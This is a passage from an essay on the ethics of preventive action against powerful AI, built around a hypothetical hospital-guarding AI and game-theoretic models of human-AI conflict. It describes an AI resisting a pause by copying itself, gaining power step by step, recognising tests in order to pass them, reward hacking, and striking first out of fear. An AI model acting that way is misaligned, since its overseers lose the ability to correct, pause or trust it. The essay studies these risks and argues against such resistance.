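Such a deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If humans put their chance at 90 per cent and the AI puts its own at 60, humans will want a share of at least 0.72 and the AI at least 0.48. These add up to 1.2, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because benchmark scores are a poor guide to military strength and nobody has ever fought such a war. Humans and AI may also analyse the same evidence in very different ways.

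A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, if one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only 20 per cent from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.64 to them. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.64 next year, because it could expect that much from fighting, and humans will keep at most 0.36. The AI might promise to ask for less, but nobody could enforce that promise. If next year's division would last long, humans have a reason to fight now, although both sides would prefer a deal they could rely on.

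Some agreements would change the balance of power, and Goldstein thinks compromise over these is unusually difficult. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker, and humans could use their new advantage to demand more. Allowing the AI a little self-improvement would likewise make humans a little weaker.

This analysis can apply to a protective AI even if its goal doesn't conflict with ours because, as Goldstein notes, power and resources help with almost any goal. A system that can protect hospitals only while it is running has a reason to keep running, even when its operators want to turn it off.

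Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent, so people may feel they have to act early. The AI may anticipate this and have a reason to act even earlier. Like the two frightened villages, both sides might be tempted to strike first out of fear, even while preferring to cooperate. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that earlier writers worried about an AI carrying out its assigned objective in a harmful way, but overlooked the possibility that it might try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat.

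*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the problem as a game in which humans either trust an AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, the game has no stable peaceful outcome. If it would do worse by fighting, its best response to trust is to cooperate. Humans who shut down an AI that would have cooperated lose the benefits it would have brought, and the shutdown itself also leaves them worse off.

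None of these models shows whether an attack by either side would wrong anyone.

### A guardian that breaks no rule

Suppose a company runs an AI system, the guardian, that protects forty hospitals from cyberattacks. It stops several attacks that would have shut down intensive-care units, and its operators want it to do more.

The company first lets the guardian spend a tenth of the hospitals' fees on rented computers, and after a year it is using fifty times as many as it started with. It can't stop a fast attack without administrator passwords, so the hospitals then hand theirs over, and so do the power companies that supply them, including some in a neighbouring country. Later, AI systems that guard banks and ports agree to share warnings with it and, in an emergency, to follow its instructions. By now the guardian could black out both countries within an hour. It has never lied, broken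 a contract or exceeded its permissions, and every step has made the hospitals safer. Hendrycks and colleagues think people could lose control of AI in this way, through a series of small and apparently sensible decisions.

While the protective AI is only acquiring computers, its operators may refuse to pay for more at any time. Refusing isn't an attack on the AI, just as a village doesn't attack its guards when it stops buying them crossbows. The neighbouring state may ask what the computers are for and monitor them, but it may not sabotage them, since nobody has yet done anything except grow stronger. The same limits apply to the AI that guards a bank, because it acts for the bank's owners, who can't authorise it to do what they have no right to do themselves.

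Unlike a spear, which works whether or not the neighbours consent, a password stops working once somebody changes it. The neighbouring state can therefore remove the danger without force by ordering its own power companies to change their passwords, so the necessity condition rules out an attack on the company's computers. The operators now have the same duty to reassure as the elders did, so they must tell people outside the company honestly what the guardian can reach. The bank's AI may refuse to connect to the guardian, shut it out of the bank's network, and warn the bank.

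The alliances are more worrying because they can make these peaceful remedies fail. If one power company changes its passwords, the guardian may still reach it through an allied system that serves the company's suppliers. All the clients could withdraw together, but any client that withdraws alone loses its protection and gains little safety. At this point, the operators should stop the guardian from growing and make sure that every client can really leave, even if the operators have no reason to suspect the guardian of anything.

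If the operators refuse and keep adding allies, the neighbouring state has a complaint about their conduct. It may cut the guardian's connections at the border and impose sanctions on the company. If those measures fail, it may well be entitled to disable whatever part of the guardian can reach the state's power stations, provided it can do so without shutting down the hospitals. It still has no right to kill the company's engineers, who have planned no attack.

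The other AI systems may leave the alliance, and they should tell their operators what they know. But they shouldn't attack the guardian on their own judgment. If two systems watch each other for signs of attack, a false alarm could start a conflict. Schelling's radar operators had the same problem, but they had more time. AI systems that can respond within seconds could start a conflict before any person has looked at the evidence.

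Others would have a complaint against the guardian itself only if it resisted its operators' order to pause, for example by copying itself onto an ally's computers. Even if it resisted only to keep the hospitals safe, it would be defying the people who entrusted it with its powers, like a guard who refuses to return the armoury keys. The patients' safety would not be enough to justify this, since people may refuse a protector, and few patients would want one that nobody could dismiss.

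### Has it any rights to lose?

Only something that can have rights can lose them. If the guardian has no rights, disabling it doesn't wrong it, and nobody needs to show that it is liable. But the company owns the guardian and patients rely on it, so an outsider would still need a justification that answered their objections, as raiders would if they burned an empty armoury.

The guardian might instead have interests that matter morally but not be responsible for the danger it poses, like McMahan's five-year-old with the dangerous genes. It would then have a right not to be destroyed that it could not forfeit, so others could justify destroying it only as the lesser evil. Oddly, this would give an AI that couldn't understand right and wrong better protection than one that could.

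If the guardian has rights and is responsible for its actions, the same rules apply to it as to human builders. It could become liable by planning a wrongful attack, but not by accepting passwords that people freely gave it. If it hid the plan from its operators, they might be liable for carelessness at most.

There is no agreed test for which of these descriptions fits a particular system. People who have to act without one have a reason to prefer measures that would be defensible under any of the descriptions. A short pause probably would be, but destroying every copy of the guardian would be much harder to defend if it turned out to have a right to exist.

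### Is a pause like a killing?

The guardian's operators can shut it down and keep its memory and its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. If they later restart it from the same state, it will have lost some time but perhaps nothing else. Shutting it down this way is more like putting a person to sleep than killing them, though putting a person to sleep against their will would also be a serious wrong.

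Deleting every copy would be much closer to killing. Retraining the guardian until its goals changed is harder to classify, because the system left running might have little in common with the original. Secretly corrupting the guardian's weights could have a similar effect, so sabotage under MAIM wouldn't always be as mild as a pause.

Because a pause does less harm, weaker evidence can justify it. A one in ten chance of massacre was not enough to justify killing twenty guards, but a much smaller chance could easily justify turning off a computer for an afternoon if nobody depended on it.

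The best objection to pausing the guardian is that the hospitals' patients depend on it. Suppose a two-day pause would let in enough attackers to cause thirty deaths on average. Suppose also that the guardian, if left running, would have a one in a thousand chance of causing a blackout in those two days that killed 20,000 people. The blackout risk amounts to twenty expected deaths, so the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the operators instead took away the guardian's power-company passwords but left it protecting the hospitals, they might prevent the blackout and cause only two expected deaths. This partial measure would be justified even though the complete pause would not be.

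Who turns the guardian off also matters. The company would be withdrawing its own help, though it may have promised the hospitals to continue. A foreign state would be taking away help that someone else was giving, much like the accomplice who cuts a family's alarm wire. The thirty deaths therefore count more heavily against the foreign state than against the company.

This objection grows stronger as people become more dependent on the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that essential services may come to rely on AI so completely that shutting it down would be ruinous. A company could then protect its system from being shut down by making it indispensable. If the company did this on purpose, it would be using the patients rather like hostages. Their lives would still count just as much in deciding whether to pause the guardian, but the company would share the blame for any deaths.

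The hospitals can avoid much of this danger by keeping a simpler backup system and staff who know how to work without computers for a week. If the company's contracts forbid backups, the neighbours have a legitimate complaint even if the guardian has done nothing alarming.

### Can anyone check what it is for?

McMahan thought that an "intentionometer" would transform the ethics of preventive attack, and an AI system might seem to offer one. Engineers can put a copy of the guardian through a thousand imaginary crises and see what it does, which nobody can do with the village elders. They can also read the guardian's records.

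But they may not understand what they read. Goldstein points out that an AI's strategies emerge from training, without anyone writing them in advance, and that systems may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those engineers tested them in. According to Rendall and colleagues, training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They also report that the most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

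Suppose 100 systems apply for a licence to guard hospitals, and ten of them would misuse their power. A test catches nine of the ten and fails none of the safe ones. A system that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent. But suppose the dangerous systems recognise the test four times out of five and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches about two of the ten, and a system that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous.

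The guardian's clean record has the same weakness, because it only shows how the guardian behaves when following the rules also gets the job done. Rendall and colleagues argue that some systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. They cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

If a test can't reliably establish the guardian's purpose, that is a good reason to give the guardian less power, but it is not evidence of hostility, because a harmless system would be just as unable to prove its purpose. Even a good result may soon be out of date, since the operators may retrain the guardian, or thieves may copy its weights and use them for something else, just as worse people might take over the armoury.

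### How long would there be to act?

The lower village had a year or two before the upper village became too strong to resist, but AI could leave others much less time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, AI would advance as far in one year as it otherwise would in ten. Goldstein adds that sudden shifts in power are more likely to cause war than gradual ones, partly because the weaker side has less time to find allies or negotiate.

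How quickly the danger grows affects what the necessity condition requires. If a week of talks raised the chance of a massacre in the valley from 10 per cent to 11, it would add two expected deaths. If it raised the chance to 40 per cent, it would add sixty, and the lower village could say with some justice that it had no time to talk.

But a short deadline doesn't make the guardian more likely to misuse its power, nor does it strengthen poor evidence that it will. Any frightened government can also claim that its last chance is passing, and outsiders will find that claim even harder to check for software than for a reactor. A short deadline is therefore a better argument for a quick pause than for a quick attack, because the operators can order a pause within minutes and can usually reverse it if they are wrong.

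People can also give themselves more time. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities so that power shifts more slowly. The guardian's clients could agree not to connect another power company until someone independent had examined the last connection. This would delay protection for some hospitals, and people might die as a result. But anyone worried about the guardian would be much less likely to have to choose between doing nothing and attacking in a hurry.

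### What would count as assurance?

The most useful assurances would protect the neighbours even if the guardian's purpose turned out to be bad. Its passwords could expire every month unless each client renewed them. Its allies could share warnings with it but take no instructions from it. The operators could keep an off-switch that the guardian can't reach. An honest company would respond a little more slowly in an emergency, as the upper village would if it stored its crossbows at the pass.

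Outside evaluators could check that these limits exist and work. They would need access to the guardian's weights and records, freedom to use tests that the company hadn't seen, and permission to publish bad results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out one of the investigations of the Hugging Face incident that Rendall and colleagues cite. Outsiders can evidently learn something from examining what AI agents have done, but METR investigated after the hack, and people need an assurance before anyone gets hurt.

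Governments will be more reluctant to let foreigners inspect their systems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier might examine a data centre on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement. The verifier would do the job of the trusted visitor in the valley, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that several states would control jointly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring. They add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, where inspectors of large data centres would miss it.

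The United States and China have begun more modestly. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

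In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the two governments were still setting up the channel. He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

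An incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American system escaped control and began attacking Chinese networks, a prompt warning might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But a government can't prove over the phone what a system is for, and one that had ordered the attack could use the same channel to call it an accident.

If an AI can have reason to fear being shut down, it may need assurances as well. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses Totschnig's later argument that people should surrender to an AI before it attacks if the chance that it has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. The paper objects that a game in which each side moves once is too simple a model of this relationship. It adds that AI systems currently have no reason to believe that people are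 looking after their welfare, and no recourse against people who break promises to them. Surrender would also make everyone's future depend on a guess about motives that nobody can yet verify.

As a much less drastic alternative, operators can promise to keep the weights of any system they pause, state the conditions for restarting it, and let someone independent review the decision. They can also have a backup ready to guard the hospitals during the pause. If the guardian's goal really is to protect patients, the backup would remove its best reason for resisting.
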